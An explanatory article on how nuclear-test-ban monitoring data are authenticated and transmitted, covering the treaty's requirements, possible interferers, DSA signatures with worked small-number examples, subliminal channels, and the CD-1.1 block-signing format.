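# Authentication and secure transmission of nuclear-test-ban monitoring data

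## What the stations send and who might interfere with it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions everywhere. Under Article I, each member state undertakes "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". To check compliance, the treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories that record tremors in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which processes them and passes them on to member states.

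The stations are on the territory of the states they monitor, and institutions of those states usually run them. A government that secretly tested a bomb would therefore have access to some of the instruments that could expose it. Authentication and secure transmission are meant to let other governments rely on the data despite this access.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Support is otherwise close to universal. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says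 nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in late August 2026, most recently Tonga's ratification. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission of the signatory states, which publishes under the name CTBTO, builds the network and runs it provisionally.

In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out nuclear tests, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing too. The Commission's head, Robert Floyd, responded to such talk in April 2026 by saying that if any state tested a weapon, "it will be known to all", according to an Associated Press report in WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That can be true only if governments that distrust one another accept the same recordings.

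### The stations

The network uses four technologies. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound monitoring produce waveform data, which are continuous recordings of vibration or pressure. Radionuclide monitoring measures radioactive particles and noble gases in air samples, and these measurements are sent as separate messages. The certified stations in the table are those that CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists as meeting the Commission's technical requirements at the end of 2025.

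| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | How it sends data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 | Continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves through the ground | 120 | 110 | When the IDC asks |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | Continuously |
| Infrasound | Air pressure waves too low to hear | 60 | 54 | Continuously |
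| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles; at 40 stations also noble gases | 80 | 73 | In separate messages |

Of the 321 stations, 293 were certified, eight were installed but not certified, and 13 had not been started. Sixteen laboratories re-examine samples from the radionuclide stations; 14 were certified for particles and only five for noble gases.

Waveform data show where and when something happened, and often whether it looks like an explosion or an earthquake, but they cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. Radionuclides can show that, but not where they came from, so analysts have to trace them back using wind data. Somebody who wanted to falsify all the evidence of an event would therefore have to falsify two kinds of record, which reach Vienna days or weeks apart.

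### From the sensor to the member states

At a seismic station, a sensor converts ground motion into a varying voltage. A digitiser samples the voltage many times a second and records the samples as time-stamped numbers. The station's computer packs these numbers into blocks, keeps a copy and sends the blocks over a communications link. At some point in this process, often inside the digitiser, the equipment attaches a digital signature, a value that lets a recipient detect later changes to the data. The signature does not protect the signal before that point.

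The blocks then enter the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI), the Commission's private network. In most cases, a small satellite dish at the station sends them via a commercial satellite to a ground hub, and a land line carries them to Vienna. Some stations connect to the GCI indirectly. Ten signatory states run more than 70 links of their own, and a further six in Antarctica, to carry data to the GCI, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The treaty's Protocol also permits seismic data to pass through a national data centre, which a state designates to handle monitoring data. In those cases, computers belonging to the host state sit between the station and Vienna.

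At the IDC, software detects signals and works out which ones from different stations belong to the same event. It issues lists of events one, four and six hours after they occur, and analysts publish a corrected bulletin within about two days. Radionuclide results take longer because the material must first drift to a station, after which sampling, measurement and processing take at least two more days. Member states can get both the raw data and the IDC's reports through secure accounts.

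Responsibility for the data passes from one organisation to another as it travels. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes stations that local institutions operate under contract with the Commission. The Commission runs the main network and the data centre. Each state runs its own national data centre and decides how much of the analysis to repeat, from reading the bulletins to reprocessing everything.

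The last link is unusual among arms control treaties. In *Putting the CTBT into practice*, Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) contrast it with nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international agency assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. Under the test ban, states make both the technical and the political judgement themselves. Governments, as well as the staff in Vienna, must therefore be able to satisfy themselves that the data are genuine, and then use the same data to convince a government that would rather not believe them.

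### What the treaty requires, and who pays

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) splits control of the stations. Article IV places the network under the authority of the organization's Technical Secretariat, but the stations are to be "owned and operated by the States hosting or otherwise taking responsibility for them". Part I of the Protocol requires host states to cooperate in accordance with the "security and authentication requirements" in the operational manuals, to let the Secretariat into a station to check equipment and communication links, and to agree to change equipment or procedures where needed to meet agreed requirements.

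Neither text specifies a signature method, a type of key or a kind of seal. The negotiators left these details to the manuals, which the states parties are to approve at their first conference. This was probably sensible for a treaty meant to last indefinitely, since cryptographic methods become outdated, but a reader can learn very little from the treaty alone about how strong the protection is.

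The treaty also bars states from interfering with elements of the verification system, although they keep the right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. Every state party has a right to all the data that reach the IDC, raw and processed. The IDC must continuously monitor the condition of stations and links, and immediately notify those responsible when one falls below the agreed level. The Secretariat may report a fault or an event, but it has no power to issue a conclusion about whether a state has complied, as the US article-by-article analysis reproduced in FAS's *Article IV* points out.

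The organization pays for most of this. For primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, it pays for operation and maintenance, including physical security "if appropriate" and the "application of agreed data authentication procedures", and for sending the data to Vienna. For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, it pays for transmission, authentication and bringing the station up to standard. It does not pay for their routine operation or physical security unless these fall under a catch-all for other costs specified in the manuals, so the host may have to pay for them itself. A state that wants one of its own additional stations certified as a supplementary source bears the expense, including the arrangements for authentication.

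These rules keep a host from using cost as an excuse for not signing or sending its data, but they depend on the organization having the money. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort. CTBTO records a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no nominal growth, and a warning that the network cannot keep running equipment past its useful life.

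Since the treaty is not in force, the Commission also cannot simply invoke the Protocol's right of access. It works under separate agreements with host states, which regulate maintenance and upgrades and exempt its equipment from customs duties. At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement, and 42 of these were in force. CTBTO announced one more signature, by Côte d'Ivoire, in March 2026. Well over a third of the hosts still have no agreement. Their stations can send data without one, but the Commission's position there is weaker.

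### Who might interfere

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with decades of experience in treaty monitoring, studied the question while the treaty was still being negotiated. In *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (February 1996), Craft wrote that the negotiators had not clearly said which threats they wanted to address, and that it was unclear whether there was any consensus on security requirements. The treaty that states adopted seven months later does not list threats either. Craft proposed four system-level threats that should drive the design, identified potential threat agents, and compiled the requirements that different parts of the monitoring community had suggested, with the rationale for each and the problems it raised.

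The parties with a motive are easier to name, because the treaty itself supplies the motives. (They are agents, and should not be mistaken for Craft's four threats.)

The most obvious adversary is a host state that wants to hide a test. It could cut off a station, alter the data on their way out, or leave the electronics alone and interfere with the sensor. It has physical access, plausible reasons to be on site and staff who know the equipment. Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997) wrote that in remote monitoring generally, the designer does not fully control the environment and the adversary may be a legitimate user. But the host cannot reach the stations in other countries. Coxhead and Jepsen expect several stations, usually in different countries, to detect most events of interest, so altering the domestic record of a large explosion would achieve little except to create a suspicious disagreement.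 The domestic stations matter most for a small explosion that distant ones might miss. The host would not need to erase such a signal entirely. The IDC reports around 100 events a day, and it might be enough to make the explosion look like an ordinary earthquake among them.

A host can also decline to send anything, which signatures cannot prevent. Inter Press Service reported in 2016 that some states, including Egypt and Iran, had not completed their stations or were not letting the data go to Vienna.

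A second kind of state would want to fabricate evidence against a rival. Its aim could be an on-site inspection, which a state may request on the basis of IMS data. If 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve, up to 40 inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. Inspections will not be available until the treaty is in force, but an accusation backed by data would do damage today. A forger who controls only its own stations faces the same obstacle as a state hiding a test, because a real explosion would normally leave matching signals elsewhere. Radionuclide data may be easier to forge, because which stations detect anything depends on the wind. A state that others have caught can do something much easier and claim that somebody else forged the evidence, so the system needs to be able to refute false denials as much as false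 recordings.

Outsiders might be hackers, saboteurs or agents of a state with no station in a useful place. To insert false data that pass the checks, they would need a station's secret key or access to its equipment. Disrupting transmission is easier. The data cross commercial satellites and, at some sites, mobile networks or the public internet, and an attacker who can block a link does not need to understand the data it carries. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, since stations already go silent for ordinary reasons such as power cuts and rodents eating the cables. Another Sandia paper from 1996, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, treated the whole system as a chain of points that handle information and recommended safeguards at several of them. Two of these safeguards are well suited to countering outsiders. One is for stations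 to offer few network services, which leaves less to break into. The other is for stations to store recent data, so that a broken link delays the record but does not destroy it.

The last possible source of interference is an employee of the organization in Vienna, who might serve a government, take a bribe or hold a grudge. Such a person could try to alter archived data, suppress a report or send a station a command that takes it out of normal recording at a convenient moment. The wide distribution of the data gives some protection. According to a set of Sandia slides, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), national data centres can check the stations' signatures themselves, so a state that takes the raw data directly could notice if the version in Vienna differed. States that read only the bulletins would have no such check. The slides also require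 stations to authenticate every remote command before acting on it.

### Four properties of the data

Each of these attackers would damage a different property of the data, and a safeguard for one property can be useless for another.

Authenticity concerns the source of the data. A block that arrives in Vienna labelled PS17, a primary seismic station in Finland, is authentic if the equipment at PS17 produced it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data since. If radionuclide station RN49 in Norway measures a trace of radioactive material and a relay on the route lowers the count, the message still comes from RN49 but has lost its integrity. The Commission and Sandia usually use the word "authentication" to cover both. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (May 1996), Draelos recommended authentication for all critical stations as the solution to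 the integrity problem.

Availability means that usable data arrive when people need them. Infrasound station IS39 in Palau was among those that needed a maintenance or recovery visit in 2025, and valid signatures on a station's earlier data cannot replace what is missing while it is down. Authentication can also reduce availability. According to the Sandia slides, the IDC does not use data with a failed signature to detect events, so an attacker who corrupts a block may still create a gap in the usable data even if the tampering is detected.

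The treaty requires comparatively little confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who have no right to them. Every state party may have a station's recordings, although the organization must protect any confidential information on civil and military activities that it comes across. A hydroacoustic station records whales as well as explosions, and its host might prefer that other governments not study everything that moves through nearby waters. Secure accounts keep out the general public but do not keep one member's data from another.

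### Hashes, keys and certificates

Authentication of the data relies on three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from data of any length and that serves as the data's fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes unpredictably when even one digit of the data changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second set of data with the same hash. A simple sum would be easy to forge. If a station records 12, 15 and 11, a forger can substitute 13, 14 and 11, and the total is still 38.

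A hash alone doesn't prove where data came from, because a forger who alters the data can calculate a new hash too. The station therefore also needs a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. To send a block of data, *m*, the station combines the block's hash, *H(m)*, with its private key to compute a signature, *s*, and sends *m* and *s* together. The recipient calculates the hash of the data that arrived and uses the public key to test whether *s* fits it. The test fails if anyone altered *m* on the way or used a different private key to make *s*.

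Recipients must then be sure that the public key belongs to the station. An attacker can also generate a key pair, sign invented data with it and claim that the public key belongs to PS17. In *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997), Craft pointed out that cryptographic authentication therefore implies an infrastructure for trusting how keys are generated and distributed. This usually involves certificates, short electronic documents that state which public key belongs to which station and for how long. Each certificate is signed by a certificate authority, a body whose own public key the recipients already hold and trust. If someone steals a station's private key, the authority can add the certificate to a public list of revoked ones, so that recipients know from what date to reject signatures made with that key.

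## Why the data are signed with public keys and not kept secret

If a station encrypted its recordings so that only the staff in Vienna could read them, the host state would have to let sealed equipment send messages out of its territory without being able to check that they contained only ground motion. The host wants to read everything the station sends, while the governments relying on the data want proof that the host has not changed them. These demands conflict if the key that lets the host read a protected message also lets it write one.

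Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on this conflict long before states negotiated the present treaty. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) announced a complete technical solution that the laboratory had developed over nearly two decades. He called the approach authentication without secrecy. The recipient can establish that a message is genuine, and everyone, including the host, can read it.

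### Reading without being able to forge

According to *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the host first appears in designs for verifying a comprehensive test ban. Simmons's simplest example begins with a 48-bit measurement. The equipment adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits, and the recipient decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. Only one in 65,536 possible encrypted messages decrypts to a message ending in 16 zeros, so a forger who invents one at random will almost certainly fail. The encryption has to mix all the bits together, or a forger could change the measurement without changing the zeros.

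If the equipment and the recipient use the same key, the recipient can give it to the host only after the message has been sent. A host that had the key earlier could encrypt an invented measurement, including the zeros, and nobody could detect the forgery. Until it receives the key, the host must trust that the message contains nothing besides the measurement. Simmons thought the risk of waiting for the key might be unacceptable for a long message.

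Public-key cryptography removes the delay. The equipment encrypts each message with a private key, and the host receives the matching public key beforehand. The host can then decrypt each message and check its contents before passing it on, but cannot forge one. A modern digital signature serves the same purpose more conveniently, because the equipment sends the data in readable form with the signature attached.

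This arrangement still leaves the monitoring government with too much power. If it built the equipment and kept a copy of the private key, it could fabricate a recording of an explosion and sign it. The host could also dismiss a genuine recording as fabricated by the monitor, and a third government would have no technical reason to believe either of them.

Simmons resolved this in 1988 by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant had to trust only the part it had contributed. A forger would need the cooperation of every participant. No participant could discredit the data on its own, for instance by publishing its secret and then claiming that anybody could have made the recordings. A third party could check the result for itself. The solution does not cover interference with the sensor, because Simmons assumed a working system for collecting the data and considered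 only what people might do to the data afterwards, such as forging, changing or resending them.

### One key for everyone, or a pair

The usual shared-key method today is a hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC. The sender and recipient both hold a secret key, *K*, and the sender calculates a code from the key and the message, *m*:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *opad*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *ipad*) ‖ *m*))

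Here *H* is a hash function, *opad* and *ipad* are fixed strings of digits, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the codes. An outsider who changes the message cannot calculate the new code without *K*.

In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin compared HMAC with a public-key signature for protecting readings sent from on-site inspectors' tablets. HMAC was faster on an ordinary desktop computer, and they recommended it for large volumes of operational data, with signatures for critical evidence. That division makes sense during an inspection but would work poorly at a monitoring station, because nobody knows in advance which minute of routine recording will become critical evidence.

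The greater problem is that anyone who can check a shared-key code can also create one. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons described how the US military dealt with a similar weakness. The National Security Agency produced matching sealed packets of random symbols. A sender opened one packet and added its symbols to a message before encrypting it, and the recipient compared them with those in the matching packet. Since anyone who obtained a packet could authenticate a fraudulent message, the packets generally had to stay under the control of two people until use. Such precautions work within one army because its members are supposed to be on the same side.

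Authentication codes based on a shared secret key would not help 188 signatory states, because any state that held a Norwegian station's key could invent Norwegian data. The station could instead share a different key with each state and attach 188 codes to every block, but each code would convince only the state that held its key. If one government showed a recording to another, the second would know that the first could have calculated the code itself. A public-key signature avoids this problem because every state can check it with the public key, but none can use that key to sign data. In 1990, Omura listed test-ban detectors and counterfeit-proof currency among the uses of this property in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*.

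Shared keys suit some monitoring equipment. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes electronic seals that Sandia developed for containers of nuclear material. The first version used shared keys because its battery had to last for several years and public-key calculations take more power. Shared keys also allow simpler electronics, which cost less and are easier for an inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer to take apart and check for hidden features. Only the inspectorate had to check the messages, so it mattered less that the key used to check a message could also be used to forge one. But staff had to load the keys by hand, and somebody could steal a key before it reached the seal.

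In the next version, the seal generated its own key pair, so the private key never had to leave the seal. But the seal sent its public key over a network at the inspected facility, and the facility's operator could replace that key with their own. The following version prevented this by adding a signing authority, which certifies a seal's public key much as a certificate authority does.

In his May 1996 report, Draelos weighed the consequences of authenticating data at different places in the network, or not at all, and recommended public-key authentication for multilateral regimes such as the test ban. In August he repeated the recommendation in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* and extended it to commands sent to the stations. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*, a 1992 paper, describes a module that Sandia had already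 built for signing treaty data and that worked with ordinary computers. The module used the proposed US Digital Signature Standard, which later became the basis for signing test-ban data.

Authentication without secrecy suits the test ban because it lets the host read seismic recordings but not edit them, and the host has no legitimate reason to remove anything from them. Monitoring warheads is harder because the data can include sensitive information. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device for that purpose, the Red Box, which combines shared and public keys so that a host can review the data and black out sensitive parts before the monitor sees them. The monitor can still establish that the rest is authentic.

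### How the Digital Signature Algorithm works

The standard's method is the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). It uses arithmetic with remainders, in which "17 mod 11" means the remainder when 17 is divided by 11, which is 6. Everyone knows three numbers: a large prime *p*, a smaller prime *q* that divides *p* − 1 exactly, and a number *g* whose powers mod *p* repeat after *q* steps. The station's private key, *x*, is a random number between 1 and *q* − 1. Its public key is

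*y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*.

Finding *x* from *y* means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can do only when the numbers are small.

To sign a message with the hash *h*, the station does the following:

1. It chooses a new, secret random number *k* between 1 and *q* − 1.
2. It calculates *r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*.
3. It calculates *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*, where *k*⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *q*.
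4. It sends the message with the signature (*r*, *s*). If *r* or *s* happens to be zero, it starts again with another *k*.

The recipient hashes the data that arrived to get *h*, and then calculates:

- *w* = *s*⁻¹ mod *q*
- *u*₁ = *hw* mod *q*
- *u*₂ = *rw* mod *q*
- *v* = (*g*^*u*₁ × *y*^*u*₂ mod *p*) mod *q*

The signature is valid if *v* = *r*. This works because the formula for *s* can be rearranged to give *k* = *u*₁ + *xu*₂ (mod *q*). Since *y* is *g*^*x*, the product *g*^*u*₁ × *y*^*u*₂ equals *g*^*k*, the number from which the station obtained *r*. The recipient computes this number without learning *k* or *x*.

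As an example with small numbers, let *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 4. The private key is 3, so the public key is 4³ mod 23 = 18. Suppose the data's hash is 7 and the station chooses *k* = 5. Then *r* = (4⁵ mod 23) mod 11 = 12 mod 11 = 1. The inverse of 5 mod 11 is 9, because 5 × 9 mod 11 = 1. So *s* = 9 × (7 + 3 × 1) mod 11 = 90 mod 11 = 2, and the signature is (1, 2).

In the check, *w* = 6 and *u*₂ = 6 for any hash. The table shows the remaining steps for the original data and for two altered versions that arrive with the same signature.

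| Hash of the data received | *u*₁ | 4^*u*₁ × 18⁶ mod 23 | *v* | Compared with *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (original) | 9 | 12 | 1 | Valid |
| 9 (altered) | 10 | 2 | 2 | Fails |
| 8 (altered) | 4 | 1 | 1 | Passes by accident |

The last row is a false acceptance. Both 12 and 1 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and with so few possible remainders, one in ten of the wrong ones would pass. The example value of *q* in the US standard of 1994 has 49 digits, which makes the chance of an accidental match negligible. Large numbers also protect the private key. In the toy example, a forger who tries successive powers of 4 gets 4, 16 and 18, and finds the private key on the third attempt.

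The random number *k* needs as much protection as the private key. Anyone who learns it for a single signature can calculate the private key, *x* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *q*, which in the example is 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. Using the same *k* for two different messages also exposes the key, because the two signatures give an observer enough equations to solve for both *k* and *x*. A device that signs continuously for years therefore needs a reliable source of random numbers.

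### Why not RSA?

RSA, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, was the best-known alternative. It can produce signatures, but the same mathematics can also encrypt messages, and many governments at the time restricted the export of encryption technology.

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, explain how this affected an unnamed monitoring organization. They describe its purpose as environmental monitoring, but it was very likely the Commission, because it had sensors in the atmosphere, the oceans and the ground and reserved 40 bytes for each signature. Some participating states did not want an organization that represented them to be responsible for spreading encryption around the world. They preferred DSA, whose private keys could in principle only make signatures and whose public keys could only check them.

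On this account, the choice of DSA was based on what else people could do with the technology, not on any finding that DSA signatures were harder to forge. The designers had considered threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several people so that a minimum number must cooperate to sign. They thought it too complicated for the stations but attractive for certificates. Choosing DSA kept them from using it there, because no practical threshold version of DSA was available and they did not want to mix algorithms. They instead divided the power to issue certificates through administrative rules.

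### A hidden message in a valid signature

Simmons showed in the 1980s that authentication equipment could secretly send out information even in messages the host could read. He called this a subliminal channel. In his simplest version, the equipment secretly has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt under the host's key to the same text, which is what the host expects to see. The equipment uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1.

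Signatures that use a random number offer much more room for hidden messages. Simmons demonstrated this in 1985 for the ElGamal scheme, a forerunner of DSA, and extended the idea to DSA itself in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994). The signer replaces the random *k* with a message. Suppose that the supplier of a digitiser has kept a copy of the private key from the toy example, 3, and the device has to send it the number 5. The device signs with *k* = 5. The resulting signature, (1, 2), is valid and looks to the host like any other. The supplier recovers the message by calculating *k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q* = 6 × 10 mod 11 = 5.

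With numbers of realistic size, each signature could carry about 160 hidden bits this way. The recipient needs the private key to read them, which is a drawback for the sender because the recipient can then also forge the station's data.

A slower method avoids sharing the key. The device tries different values of *k* until *r* has a pattern the recipient will recognise. With *k* = 1, the toy station would produce the signature (4, 8) for the same data, which is also valid. If an odd *r* means yes and an even *r* means no, each signature can carry the answer to one question. According to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, hiding ten bits in one signature takes about a thousand attempts on average. At ten bits per signature, 16 signatures could reveal an entire 160-bit private key.

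Concern about hidden bits in the messages was originally greatest for nuclear missiles. One proposal would have moved missiles among a larger number of silos, with sensors that let the other side count the missiles without learning where they were. Anderson and colleagues point out that even a few hidden bits per message could eventually have revealed a silo's location and helped an attacker plan a first strike. The blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that nobody ever used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost and not to the flaw he had found.

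Researchers disagreed about how much DSA lends itself to hidden messages. An abstract by Simmons, reposted in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), called it "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Some people suspected that its designers had intended this, but a senior NSA official denied it. In 1996 Anderson and colleagues sided with the official. They found that ElGamal signatures have an additional channel, which carries many hidden bits without requiring the sender to give up the whole private key. It exploits the small factors of *p* − 1, for which discrete logarithms are easy to calculate. DSA closes this channel because it works in a group of prime size *q*, which has no small factors. This makes it hard to maintain that DSA was designed for hidden messages, but the host of a DSA station would still have to worry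 about the two methods above.

A country hosting a test-ban station has less to lose from hidden messages than the owner of a missile silo, because the treaty lists the stations' locations and the recordings are open to all member states. The most valuable secret in the equipment may be the private key. A dishonest supplier who obtained it through a subliminal channel could sign invented data in the station's name, so guarding against hidden messages also protects the host from a false accusation.

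### What a suspicious host can do

The simplest precaution is to examine the equipment. Crawford and Chadwick report that the developers used OpenSSL, a cryptographic toolkit whose source code anyone can read, for some of the signing software. Where possible, they also got contractors to place their own code in escrow, where it could be examined without becoming public. Examining the code helps only if the device at the station runs that same code. A host could insist on choosing a few devices at random and taking them apart, but it would still have to trust the rest.

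A rule that fixes *k* for each message would prevent the device from hiding anything in *k*, but the host cannot easily confirm that the device follows the rule. The obvious check requires either *k* or the private key, and the host could use either one to forge the data.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, suggested that the host country act as an "active warden" in treaty verification. The term extends Simmons's comparison with two prisoners who exchange messages through a warden. An ordinary warden only reads the messages, but an active warden also changes the random numbers in them. In Desmedt's signature scheme, the device chooses a random number and commits to it by sending the host an encrypted copy. The host then sends its own random number. The device has to sign using the product of the two, and afterwards reveals its original number so that the host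 can check this. Neither side can control the product, because each has to choose its number before it knows the other's.

This would be awkward at a test-ban station. Under DSA, the host must help to randomise *k* without learning its value, whereas Desmedt used a different signature scheme in which the host can safely learn the random number. The host's computer would also have to take part in every signature, around the clock, and a fault there would interrupt the data. Desmedt considered his signature scheme less practical than another of his protocols, in which the recipient puts random questions to the sender through the warden. But that protocol convinces only the recipient who asks the questions, and only at the time. It leaves no lasting proof to show a third state, and providing such proof was the main reason for using public-key signatures. Neither scheme, even if perfect, would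 stop a device from hiding information in the timing of its transmissions, which Desmedt left to separate measures.

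## How seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data are signed

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record continuously, so their equipment divides the data into short blocks, typically ten seconds long, and signs each block separately. With ten-second blocks, each channel, such as the vertical movement recorded by one seismometer, needs 8,640 signatures a day.

CD-1.1, the IDC's format for continuous data, defines both the layout of the blocks and how computers exchange them. Manufacturers explain how it works in practice in manuals such as Canadian firm Nanometrics' *NmxToCD11 Version 1.12 User Guide* (2005) and British firm Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010). Both follow a December 2001 revision of the specification. According to Herrington, Rembold and colleagues in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*,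 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request, have to sign ordinary messages as radionuclide stations do.

### From the sensor to a signed block

An example in the Güralp manual has three channels, for vertical, north-south and east-west ground motion. The equipment measures each channel 80 times a second, producing 800 numbers per channel every ten seconds.

The digitiser also needs accurate time, because analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reached different stations. It checks its clock against a pulse that a satellite navigation receiver produces once a second. If the receiver loses the satellite signal, the digitiser keeps time with its own crystal and estimates the most that the crystal could have drifted. Güralp's equipment adds a warning to the data when the timing error reaches a set limit, normally 1,000 microseconds.

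The next step, compression, is optional. Each uncompressed sample takes four bytes, so 800 samples take 3,200. The format allows Canadian compression, which stores the changes in the differences between successive samples. For example, the samples 100, 104, 109, 115 and 122 differ by 4, 5, 6 and 7, which grow by 1 each time. Small numbers take fewer bits, and the recipient can reverse the steps to recover the exact samples. In Güralp's example, each channel's samples and accompanying information fit into 600 bytes.

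The equipment packs the samples into a channel subframe, together with the channel's name, its calibration, the time of the first sample and a set of status bits. It then hashes the subframe, and a cryptographic card signs the hash. A DSA signature is 40 bytes, 20 for each of the numbers *r* and *s*.

The equipment compresses the data before signing them, so a computer further along the route cannot unpack the samples and compress them differently without invalidating the signature. Nanometrics' digitiser sends the samples and the signed headers separately, in the company's own format, to a station computer, where software puts them back together. The signature passes only if the result is identical to what the digitiser signed, so a bug in that software could look like tampering when the data reach Vienna.

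### From the station to Vienna

The station computer combines subframes from the same ten seconds into a frame. At an array, a station with many sensors spread over an area, subframes arrive by different routes and in unpredictable numbers, so the computer waits a fixed time for them.

Güralp Systems gives the example of three remote sensors whose links delay data by one, two and three seconds. All three sensors start a ten-second subframe at the same moment. The first subframe arrives after 11 seconds and starts a three-second timer, so the frame leaves after 14 seconds with all three subframes. If the slowest link breaks for five seconds, its subframe arrives after 18 seconds, misses the frame and leaves in a separate one after 21 seconds. An eight-second timer would have kept the three subframes together but delayed them all until 19 seconds.

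The data centre in Vienna therefore regularly receives frames with a missing channel that arrives later. Anyone who held back one channel for a few seconds or minutes would produce the same pattern as a poor radio link.

The station computer contacts a fixed network address at the data centre, receives a second address in reply and reconnects there to send its frames. It gives each frame a sequence number and keeps a list of each frame's number and time. Every so often the data centre returns an "acknack" frame, which shows which frames have arrived and which are missing. If frames 501 and 503 have arrived but 502 has not, the station looks up the time of frame 502, takes the data from its store and sends them again. It removes acknowledged frames from the list.

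After a complete loss of the connection, Nanometrics' software sends the newest data first. Güralp's software offers a choice of order and labels newest-first as the Commission's preference. This order gets recent recordings to analysts quickly, but the oldest missing data arrive last. Nanometrics' system stores several days of data, and Güralp's manual explains how to keep at least 14 complete days. If an outage lasts longer than the storage period, some data are permanently lost.

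Acknowledgements are a weak point in at least one of these products, Güralp's software, which does not check the authentication of frames from the data centre. An attacker who controlled the link could therefore acknowledge a frame that never arrived, and the station would take it off the list and probably not send it again. A station operator could cause the same gap by clearing the list with a maintenance command. Neither could fill the gap with false data this way, and the station would keep its own copy until it needed the space.

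### What each field catches

| Field | What it reveals | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature size and value | A change to the data after signing | False data that entered before signing |
| Key identifier | Which key, and so which certificate, to use for the check | Misuse of the correct key |
| Time stamp | An old block sent again, or blocks in the wrong order | Data from a station with a wrong clock |
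| Sequence number | A frame lost on the way | Data that never entered a frame |
| Clock status | Loss of the satellite signal, or too large a clock error | A convincing false satellite signal |
| Tamper status | A door, housing or seal that opened during the block | A disconnected or wrongly configured switch |
| Checksum | Accidental damage during transmission | Any deliberate change by somebody who recalculates it |

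As with a hash alone, an attacker who changes the data can calculate a new checksum. Suppose a station multiplied the first sample by one, the second by two and the third by three, and added the results. For the samples 20, 35 and 18, the checksum would be 144. If noise on the line turned 35 into 45, the recipient would calculate 164 and detect the error. An attacker who changed 35 to 45 would send 164 as the checksum. Real formulas catch many more kinds of accidental damage, but they are also public.

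Signing the time of each block protects against replay, a subtler attack in which somebody records a quiet night's data and sends them again during a nuclear test. The signatures on the old blocks would still be valid, but the blocks would carry their original times, and changing a time would invalidate the signature. For the same reason, an attacker cannot reorder the blocks within an hour undetected.

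Sequence numbers help much less against replay. They belong to one connection, so when a station sends the same data to two recipients, the numbers can differ. The digitiser also signs its subframes before the station computer assigns a number, so its signatures cannot cover the number. Sequence numbers mainly help to find accidental losses quickly.

The protection against replay depends on the digitiser's clock being right. A host who broadcast a false navigation signal might be able to set the clock a day ahead, collect an hour of quiet, validly signed data, and release it the next day in place of the real data. But the station would have no data with the correct timestamps to send for the hour of the recording, and the host would have to pass off that gap as an outage. The clock's jump might also show up in the status fields.

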